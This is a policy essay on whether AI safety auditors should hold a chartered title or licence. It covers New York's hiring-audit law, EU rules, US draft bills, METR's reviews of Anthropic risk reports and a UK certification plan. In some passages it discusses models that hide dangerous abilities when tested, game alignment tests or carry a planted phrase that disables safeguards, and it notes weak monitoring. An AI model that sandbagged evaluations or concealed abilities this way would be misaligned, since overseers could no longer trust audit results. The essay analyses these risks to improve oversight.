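ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers a company's procedures for assessing risk. A company can have well-organised procedures and still release a dangerous model because its assessments are wrong, so an insurer would be mistaken to accept the certificate as proof that a model is safe.

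### New York City's independent auditor

New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of an algorithmic system, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. It covers software that employers use to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. The employer must have the tool audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using it. The city has enforced the law since July 2023, with fines that start at $500, according to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*.

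The audit that Local Law 144 requires is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides that by the share for the group it selects at the highest rate. If the tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

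The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything in the audit. They exclude three kinds of people:

- anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool
- anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or for the company that supplies the tool
- anyone with a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company at that time

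All three exclusions concern conflicts of interest. The definition requires no qualification, experience or knowledge of statistics, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors, so it cannot strike anyone off. These gaps may be tolerable for this audit, because another person with the same data could repeat the calculation. But the definition would be a poor model for a safety audit, where the auditor has to decide what to test.

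For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found wide disagreement over who counted as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and software suppliers. The law requires employers to have an audit but gives auditors no right to information comparable to that of company auditors.

Most employers have not yet reached the point where the choice of auditor matters. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers covered by New York City's Local Law 144 and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement and lets each employer decide whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer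 uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one.

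The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog that reposted the Comptroller's statement, adds that applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they can hardly complain. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department also reviewed the published bias audits inadequately. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

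A protected title might have made the 18 published audits more credible, but it would not have solved the larger problem, which was that nobody could tell who was required to have an audit.

### Three European tests

The EU's AI Act (2024) uses something close to a licence, but for organisations. Some high-risk AI systems need a certificate that only a "notified body" may issue, whatever titles other auditors hold. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has assessed and approved. It must have competent staff and be independent of the developer and its competitors, and it may not have helped to design the system. The authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its approval.

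This strong control applies to few AI systems. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, developers check their own systems. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need a notified body, and their developers can often avoid one by following official standards. New York City requires an outside audit of hiring tools, which the AI Act does not. AI built into products such as medical devices generally goes through the checks that already apply to the product.

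Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit examines how they meet their duties under the Act, which include assessing the risks their services create for society, so it can cover their recommendation algorithms.

Article 37 has no register of auditors, but its conditions are much more extensive than New York's. Auditors must have proven expertise in risk management and technical competence, and must have shown objectivity and professional ethics. They may not accept a fee that depends on the result, or sell the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before or after the audit. The platform must change auditor after ten years in a row, and must give its auditor access to data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

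These rules are close to company audit law, and large accountancy firms did most of the first audits. This suggests that when a law requires proven competence in a field with no profession of its own, clients turn to a neighbouring profession that already has titles, insurance and standard procedures. Accountants' record on independence is only partly reassuring, as KPMG's audits of Carillion show, and their training does not cover recommendation algorithms.

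The third test is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most powerful models, signatories agree to bring in "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, and good information security. The developer decides who qualifies, though the European Commission's AI Office oversees compliance.

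A developer can go without an outside evaluator if the model is similar enough to one it has already shown to be safe, or if an early search finds nobody suitable. The second exception resembles the one in the family courts' rule on experts, but an AI developer, unlike a family judge, may have a commercial interest in the search failing.

### Two bills before Congress

In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a framework that called on Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful AI models and sought legal authority for the government to block dangerous ones, according to Quartz (2026).

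On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its models. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

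*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the draft contains no standards or licence for evaluators, who could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could not set standards later either. This is what Friedman calls registration, which would help the government trace an evaluator after a disaster but would not show whether the evaluator is competent.

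Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote on social media that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The forecast is plausible because the developer pays the auditor. Carillion's audits show that licensing would not remove the pressure to be lenient, but auditors who could lose their licence would have a reason to resist it.

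Even highly qualified evaluators would have limited influence. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Hashim adds that the Commerce Department would have to make its own case in federal court, where the evaluator's findings would be one piece of evidence among others and would receive no deference.

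Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape their developers' control. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part of the bill that overrides state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company's head of federal affairs suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

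The rival FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would set standards for evaluators and license them. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June, according to Roll Call (2026). That draft called the evaluators "independent verification organizations", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would collect licensing fees from them, and its authority would lapse three years after the bill became law, according to ArcaMax. Because the licence might then disappear, it would be a weak basis for a new profession.

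Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft of this bill the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good by overriding too many state laws.

The American and European rules differ mainly in who decides whether an auditor is good enough:

| Rule | Who decides whether the auditor qualifies | Does the test cover competence? |
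|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer | No |
| EU AI Act | A national authority, in advance | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform | Yes |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The evaluator | No |
| FRONTIER Act | The federal government, through a licence | Yes |

None of the six laws requires the auditor to hold a particular title. Under three of them, the audited organisation decides whether its own auditor is qualified. A register would be most useful there, because the law could refer to it.

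### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI safety audits already take place without any of these laws. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports.

One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Its argument rests partly on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through their whole behaviour and that Anthropic has failed to notice. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

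Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR. They called their work "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. They report that METR changed some wording and improved a point of method after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions.

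The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

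A certificate reading "risk: low" would have been accurate, but it would have left out the most useful part of the review. The reviewers' reason for agreeing could stop holding with the next, more capable model, and the same methods might not reveal the change. The review is also limited as an audit because the reviewers judged the argument in Anthropic's report without testing the models themselves. They could assess whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but they had little means of finding out whether the evidence was complete.

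Access has varied from one review to the next. When METR wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March, it received an unredacted report and other materials, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. The three reviewers had started work before these terms existed, so they did not benefit from them. METR has no statutory right to any of this access.

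The first results of the wider access came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. METR made this disagreement public even though it had desks in Anthropic's office.

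Better access did not give readers better evidence, however. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, much as a CHECK report must list the customer's restrictions. But readers must largely trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says could plausibly be read in several ways.

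That trust rests on METR's reputation, since no register certifies its staff. A title might help a less well-known evaluator, but an awarding body would first need to know what to test candidates on. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks the current talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to game them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that standards cannot develop while everyone has to rely on judgements they cannot inspect. Redactions on the scale of November's would slow that development, because other evaluators cannot learn from evidence they never see.

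## A chartered title for AI auditors: the UK plan and how it would work

The UK government had taken a milder version of Cotra's view a year earlier. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, backed a new AI assurance profession but said that setting up a regulated body for it immediately "may be premature".

They had a commercial reason to act. The government counted more than 524 companies and about 12,500 workers in Britain's AI assurance market, but customers had no good way to tell which companies did careful work. Certificates in AI assurance already existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS.

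### Why the government started with people

The government considered three kinds of approval. For a firm that tests recruitment software for bias, approval could apply to the people who run the tests, the testing method or the firm itself.

It thought certifying methods would be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have opted out because of the cost. AI audits are also often made to order. A certificate for one method could discourage a firm from improving it, or suggest that experts agree when they don't. The problem with accrediting firms was simply that few standards existed for UKAS to accredit them against.

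The government thought that certifying or registering individuals had the most potential in the near term, because firms could then show that they employ competent staff. But one of its objections to certifying methods also applies to certifying people. If experts don't agree on how to test a model, an examiner will struggle to decide which candidates do it well.

Under the government's plan, a consortium would first write a code of ethics and a skills framework and work out what information auditors need. It would then work towards certifying or registering individuals, perhaps starting with auditors, because auditing is more mature than the rest of the market. The roadmap does not propose protecting the title "AI auditor" in law.

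The government cited the UK Cyber Security Council as a model. Its register is still small, and it grew partly because the CHECK scheme made the Council's titles compulsory for some government work. The roadmap contains no similar commitment by a government buyer to require qualified AI auditors.

### The consortium's first year

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 for an initial term of one year. It is led by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, a professional body with a royal charter and about 70,000 members. According to BCS, the other founding members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. The trade association techUK runs an industry advisory group, so companies that build and buy AI will have a say in the rules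 for AI auditors. That will help keep the rules practical, but it also gives those companies a chance to soften them.

In its first year, the consortium is due to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements on access to information. BCS says it will also make recommendations on data standards, international recognition and the future of the profession.

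The register may at first show only that auditors have promised to follow a code of ethics. BCS describes a professional register as "a likely mechanism" for showing that someone follows the code. Unless the consortium links the register to the skills framework, it would list people whether or not they can test a model. Friedman would have called such a list registration. The consortium has left the choice between certification and registration, and the route to formal recognition, to the longer-term workstream.

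Progress by late 2026 was hard to measure. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported that BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, told an Edinburgh conference in September that AI assurance was still an emerging field, in which people used the term in different ways and career routes were still developing. On 30 November, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) said delivery of the roadmap was "well underway". The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement, which could help with the lack of agreed tests. Buckley's announcement for techUK mentions no finished code, framework or register, but the consortium still had about half its year left.

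techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) calls auditing the likely starting point for certification. BCS has wanted to go further for some time. Before the 2024 general election its president, Alastair Revell, asked the next government to make chartered status a licence to practise in areas such as AI. Revell conceded that when BCS removes a member, "we can't stop people from practising, because we don't regulate them", according to Say (2024), in *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be 'struck off'*.

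### What auditors and the public want

The best evidence on what people in the field think is *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. The researchers interviewed 15 people who audit or evaluate AI systems, write standards or train auditors. Nearly all the interviewees favoured some kind of certification or accreditation. They broadly agreed that assurance needs technical knowledge, a grasp of law and policy, and experience of managing risk, but not on how to apply these in practice.

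The interviewees also disagreed about who should award certificates, and many thought their own organisation was best placed to do it. They are a small group with something to gain from the answer, so their enthusiasm for certification is weak evidence that it works. Their doubts are more persuasive because they run against that interest. One person who favoured certification admitted that some certificates "just look nice" while others show real ability, and that it is hard to tell them apart. Another thought that people who already had the expertise did not need another certificate. The researchers point out that if the best auditors stay away, a certificate could come to suggest a lack of practical experience.

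The public is more supportive. YouGov surveyed 2,202 UK adults in August 2025 for BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025), and 82% agreed that people in high-impact AI roles should have to be chartered or professionally registered. Three-quarters said they would trust an IT professional more if the person were on a register and bound by a code of conduct, though only 21% said "a lot more".

YouGov asked about people working with AI in general, not auditors, and the published findings don't suggest that it mentioned any drawbacks, such as higher prices or fewer people to hire. BCS, which keeps a register of its own, commissioned the poll. The result is still a useful warning about how people might read a title. Groves and colleagues cite another UK survey, in which 53% wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale. People who already overestimate how much AI is checked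 could easily take a chartered auditor's signature as proof that a model is safe.

### The title BCS already awards

BCS could create an AI auditing title fairly quickly by adapting Chartered IT Professional, which it awards itself and through bodies it licenses. BCS's *CITP standard* requires applicants to choose at least four skills from a standard industry framework and show advanced ability in two of them. They also describe decisions they have made and problems they have solved at work. The standard lists six specialisms, including cyber security and data, but none for AI or auditing. BCS does say in *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community* that the title "now recognises AI expertise".

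The assessment relies mainly on paperwork. BCS's *Chartered IT Professional (CITP)* describes a written application, a reference from someone who knows the applicant's work, a review by a trained volunteer who holds the title, and a final decision by a panel. Applying costs £160, and staying on the register costs £46 a year. The certificate of current competence lasts five years, although BCS's *Guide to Professional Registrations* mentions revalidation every three years.

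A written account of past work may be enough to assess a manager who runs hospital IT systems, because an employer can see whether the systems work. But a safety auditor's main skill is finding faults that others have missed, and a written account of past audits won't reveal any that the applicant also missed.

### What a Chartered AI Auditor would need

Nobody has published a specification for a Chartered AI Auditor. A credible one could borrow most of its parts from professions that already have a title.

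BCS has the charter and administrative systems to award the title, but many people who can judge a model test work elsewhere. A separate board with a majority of outsiders could set the standard and license BCS, an accountancy institute and a security testing body to assess candidates against it. The Privy Council Office would expect the new designation to meet its criteria. BCS promotes its members and has campaigned for compulsory registration, so it should not be the only judge of whether the scheme is working.

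**Assessment.** The title should have at least two tracks. Alan Turing Institute research for the roadmap found that people who audit a company's governance need more skill in leadership and strategy, while those who assess the technology need deeper technical knowledge. On the technical track, examiners could give candidates a few days to examine a model with a deliberately hidden fault, such as a phrase that switches off its safeguards. They would mark each report on what the candidate found and whether the tests supported its conclusions. A candidate who missed the fault might still deserve to pass if they explained which kinds of fault the tests could not detect, but should fail if they called the model safe.

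**Renewal.** Chartered security testers retake an exam every three years. AI auditors should probably take a new practical test every two years, because the systems they audit change faster. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that methods for evaluating agents (AI systems that act with some independence) were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

A code of conduct would require title holders to turn down work for any developer in which they had a financial interest. They would have to list in each report what the developer refused to show them, and record the tests they ran and the ones they left out. They would also have to report an imminent danger to the relevant authority, even if the client objected.

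BCS can already expel members who break its code of conduct (BCS, 2022). For auditors, a panel should also be able to remove the title for weak work. The panel would have to look for weak work itself, because satisfied developers don't complain. Registration could require title holders to include a clause in every contract letting inspectors see a random sample of their files. Someone outside the awarding body should be able to reopen a decision that looks too lenient.

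A practical test for every candidate would cost far more than £160. The UK Cyber Security Council has struggled to find enough assessors and cover its costs even though its assessment is simpler, so the government would probably have to pay for the first few years.

### Five situations that would test the title

If a developer wants an audit before releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the title as specified above would help in some situations and do very little in others.

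A developer could still hire an evaluator without the title who offers to do the work in half the time. An insurer could see that the evaluator isn't on the register, but not whether they are incompetent or never applied. To give developers a reason to hire titled auditors, somebody would have to make the title a condition of something they want, as the National Cyber Security Centre did for penetration testing. An insurer could refuse cover without an audit by a titled auditor, or Parliament could require one before release. The insurer's rule would be quicker to introduce, but a developer that needs no insurance could ignore it.

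An auditor expelled for inventing test results could set up as an "independent AI evaluator". The awarding body could go to court if the auditor kept using "Chartered AI Auditor", and its public notice of the expulsion would turn up in a search. But the body could not stop the auditor from doing the work or using the new label. Protecting the phrase "AI auditor" by statute would not help much, because "evaluator" is already a common name for the same job. Only a rule about who may do safety audits would keep this person out of them. If the government later accredits firms, it could bar them from assigning expelled auditors to audits, which would cover part of the market without a new Act.

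**The developer withholds information.** The auditor asks for a version of the model without its safeguards, to test what it could do if someone removed them, and the developer refuses. The code would require the auditor either to decline to sign or to state the refusal in the report. That protects readers who see the whole report, but the auditor still has no access to that version of the model, and the developer can look for a less demanding auditor. AI auditors need a right to information, like the one company auditors have.

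The roadmap promises less. The consortium will map what different kinds of audit require, from a few documents to full access to a model's inner workings, and the government will later look for ways to encourage good practice. Developers' worry about trade secrets is legitimate, but technology may partly solve it. The government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, protected computing environments in which outsiders can evaluate a model without seeing its confidential details.

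**The client picks a lenient auditor.** Suppose fifty people hold the title, and the developer knows which of them tends to be lenient. This auditor is competent and honest, so a disciplinary panel has no grounds to act. The title sets a minimum standard but leaves the developer free to choose among those who meet it. *Going pro?* reserves "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the company they examine, so by that definition even a chartered auditor hired by the developer is a second party. A regulator or insurer could choose the auditor instead and bill the developer. A milder rule would require the developer to disclose every auditor it approached and publish the reason if it dropped one.

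If a model hides a dangerous ability whenever it detects a test, nobody has a reliable way to catch it, so even the best auditor in the country would sign a clean report. The title would make things slightly worse if readers trusted that report more because a chartered auditor signed it.

If one model in ten had the hidden danger and the best tests caught it three times in ten, with no false alarms, a clean report would lower the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10% to about 7%. Tests that caught it nine times in ten would lower the chance to about 1%. Professional rules can't make up for weak tests, so the only remedies are better tests and a rule for deciding what to release when the tests are weak. METR's reviewers had a similar worry that Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk.

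### How much a buyer could infer from the title

Even where good tests exist, the value of the title depends on how well the assessors sort applicants and on how many people apply. In a hypothetical field of 200 AI auditors, 80 are competent. Half the field applies, including 40 of the competent auditors. The assessors pass 90% of the competent applicants and 20% of the others. That gives 36 competent title holders and 12 incompetent ones, so 75% of title holders are competent, compared with 40% of the field.

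A buyer who picks a title holder at random therefore does much better than one who picks anybody. But 29% of the people without the title are competent too, because most of them never applied. Their share depends heavily on take-up:

| Share of the field that applies | Competent among title holders | Competent among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 75% | 8% |
| Half | 75% | 29% |
| One person in 70 | 75% | 40% |

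The last row uses an assumed application rate about as low as the ratio of people on the cyber security register to jobs in the field. At that rate, a buyer can infer almost nothing from an auditor's lack of a title, and an insurer who required one would turn away about 99% of competent auditors.

The table also assumes that good and bad auditors are equally likely to apply, but one of the practitioners predicted that experienced people wouldn't bother. If only 20 of the 100 applicants were competent, 53% of title holders would be competent, against 37% of everyone else, and the title would be of little use.

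Assessors improve the register more by failing weak candidates than by passing strong ones. If they passed every competent applicant in the original example, the share of title holders who are competent would rise only from 75% to 77%. If they instead passed half as many incompetent applicants, it would rise to 86%. So a new body under pressure to fill its register should be reluctant to lower its standards.

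Skills also go out of date. Suppose that a fifth of the competent holders fall behind each year and don't catch up. Without a retest, 60% of holders would be competent after one year, 38% after three years and 25% after five years, which is how long BCS's certificate of current competence lasts. A retest in the third year, as accurate as the first assessment, would raise the share to 74%, but fewer than half of the 48 holders would keep the title.

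The rate of decay is a guess, and many people would study before a retest. But in any field where methods change quickly, frequent retests keep the title informative and make the register smaller. The smaller register matters a great deal if the law or an insurer allows only people on it to do the work.

### Stopping at a title or going on to a licence

In the hypothetical field, a law limiting AI audits to title holders would immediately exclude 152 people, 44 of them competent. If the other half of the field could apply for the title first, the law would exclude 104 people, only eight of them competent. Either way, the number of auditors would fall by at least half, so the remaining auditors could charge more and developers would wait longer for audits.

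Economists have found similar effects in ordinary occupations. In *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (2019), Blair and Chung compared neighbouring areas across American state borders where only one state required a licence. They estimated that licensing reduced the number of people working in an occupation by 17% to 27% on average.

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato et al., 2020) studies a large website for hiring tradespeople. In states with stricter licensing rules, tradespeople faced less competition and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied with the work. A verified licence also had little influence on whom customers hired, compared with reviews and price. This is a problem for voluntary titles too, since they only work if buyers pay attention to them.

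Licensing sometimes improves quality. Anderson and colleagues, in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), studied American midwifery laws from 1900 to 1940 and found that requiring a licence cut deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. A likely explanation is that people already knew clean hands and instruments prevented infection, so examiners had something useful to test.

The three studies suggest that a licence is worthwhile when customers can't judge the work for themselves but examiners can. Homeowners can mostly see whether a tap still leaks, so a plumber's licence may add little. AI safety audits meet the first condition as fully as midwifery did, but at present they meet the second only in part. Examiners could test whether a candidate can find a planted fault, but they can't test for methods that nobody has invented yet.

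A licence could also favour firms that are already large. One interviewee in *Going pro?* complained that the audit requirements of the EU's Digital Services Act were so demanding that the work had in practice gone to the Big Four accountancy firms. Another wanted annual audits to become compulsory in 2027, so that developers would expect to be checked and the profession would have the customers it needs to grow. The two positions are compatible, because a law can require an audit without saying who may do it. But New York City passed such a law, and the independent auditors it requires need no qualifications.

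*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, by NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023), goes further than a chartered title and argues for a statutory profession. They propose an "AI Architect" whose signature certain AI systems would need during development and before deployment. The architect would be personally responsible, would carry insurance and could be struck off. They argue that holding only companies responsible is not enough, because people incorporate businesses to limit personal liability.

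Their evidence is a survey of Ireland's 229 regulated professions, of which 69 must carry professional indemnity insurance. All 69 deal with people's health, safety or rights, as AI does. This is a good reason to ask whether AI belongs on the list, but not to think that a licence would work for AI. They offer no evidence on prices or quality, and they acknowledge that Canada has had trouble regulating software engineering because the work overlaps with ordinary software development.

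On this evidence, the government was right not to license AI assurance as a whole in 2025. A narrow licence, required only for signing safety reports on the few models that could cause mass harm, is easier to defend. It would affect a handful of developers and would not apply to people who check recruitment software. Parliament could set a start date several years ahead, so that people have a reason to apply for the title now. That date might be postponed repeatedly, as the reform of company audit was, but if licensing starts too soon, auditors could be certified for knowing tests that don't work.

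### Who answers for a team, or for an AI

A chartered title goes to an individual, but the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed thought no one person was likely to have deep expertise in everything an audit needs. They preferred teams that combine, for example, a lawyer, a statistician and a risk manager.

Company audit and CHECK solve this by making one named person responsible for the whole job. A titled AI auditor could take on the same responsibility, provided the report also names who did which part. Otherwise, an expert on corporate governance could sign for model tests that only a junior colleague understood, and the signature may hide the weakness it is meant to prevent. The rule could require a title holder from the technical track to sign for the tests and one from the governance track to sign for the rest, with one of them responsible for the conclusion.

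The firm has to be answerable too, because it sets the deadline and the budget and is more likely than an employee to be able to pay compensation. Insurance would help with ordinary claims, but no auditor's policy will cover the harm from a catastrophe, so the threat of losing the title may do more than the threat of a lawsuit to keep a safety auditor careful.

AI systems already do some audit work. Anthropic's July risk report included a review of the assessment by one of the company's own models. An AI system can run thousands of tests overnight, but it can't join a register or lose its livelihood, so a human has to answer for what it does. A sensible code would require the person signing the audit to test the system on models with known faults, check a sample of its results by hand and say in the report how much of the audit the system did. It would also bar auditors from signing for findings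 they could not explain.

An auditor who uses a developer's AI system to test that developer's next model also has a new kind of conflict of interest, because the company being audited has supplied one of the tools used to judge it. Existing independence rules deal with people's jobs and investments, so they would not cover this. The code would need to require that at least part of the testing not depend on the client's own AI.

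Peter Meehan signed the Carillion audit before his team had finished some of the checks. An auditor with a thousand pages of AI-generated results will also be tempted to sign before reading them, and only an inspector who examines the audit file can tell whether the auditor read them.

### Staff who talk to outside evaluators

An auditor depends on the developer's employees to explain what the documents leave out, and those employees may be risking their jobs. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

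The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right.

A professional code would have given the researchers limited protection. They worked for the developer, so a title for outside auditors would not have covered them. The consortium is still considering how far its profession should include people who do assurance work inside companies. If it does include them, a code could require them to answer an evaluator's questions honestly, and a researcher could point to that duty when a manager objected. But a code binds only the people who sign it, so the employer could still dismiss the researcher. Most codes also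 require confidentiality, so OpenAI could have complained to the professional body about the conduct the researchers were defending.

That complaint might have helped both sides, though it could not have given anyone their job back. An independent panel could have heard the evidence and published its reasons, whereas the public now has only OpenAI's account and the researchers' reply.

BCS's *Living with AI and emerging technologies* calls for "strong and supported routes for whistleblowing" for technology staff, but the support would have to come from employers or the law. NiFhaolain and colleagues propose making it part of the statutory profession, so that a company could not lawfully dismiss a professional for carrying out a legally protected duty. Company law takes a more direct approach by obliging all staff, titled or not, to answer the auditor's questions, so an employee who does so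 is obeying the law.

AI safety audits could have a modest version of this without new legislation. A chartered auditor could refuse to start work until the developer had agreed in the contract which staff may speak to the audit team, what they may share, and that they will not be punished for doing so. If the developer broke that agreement, the auditor would have to say so in the report.
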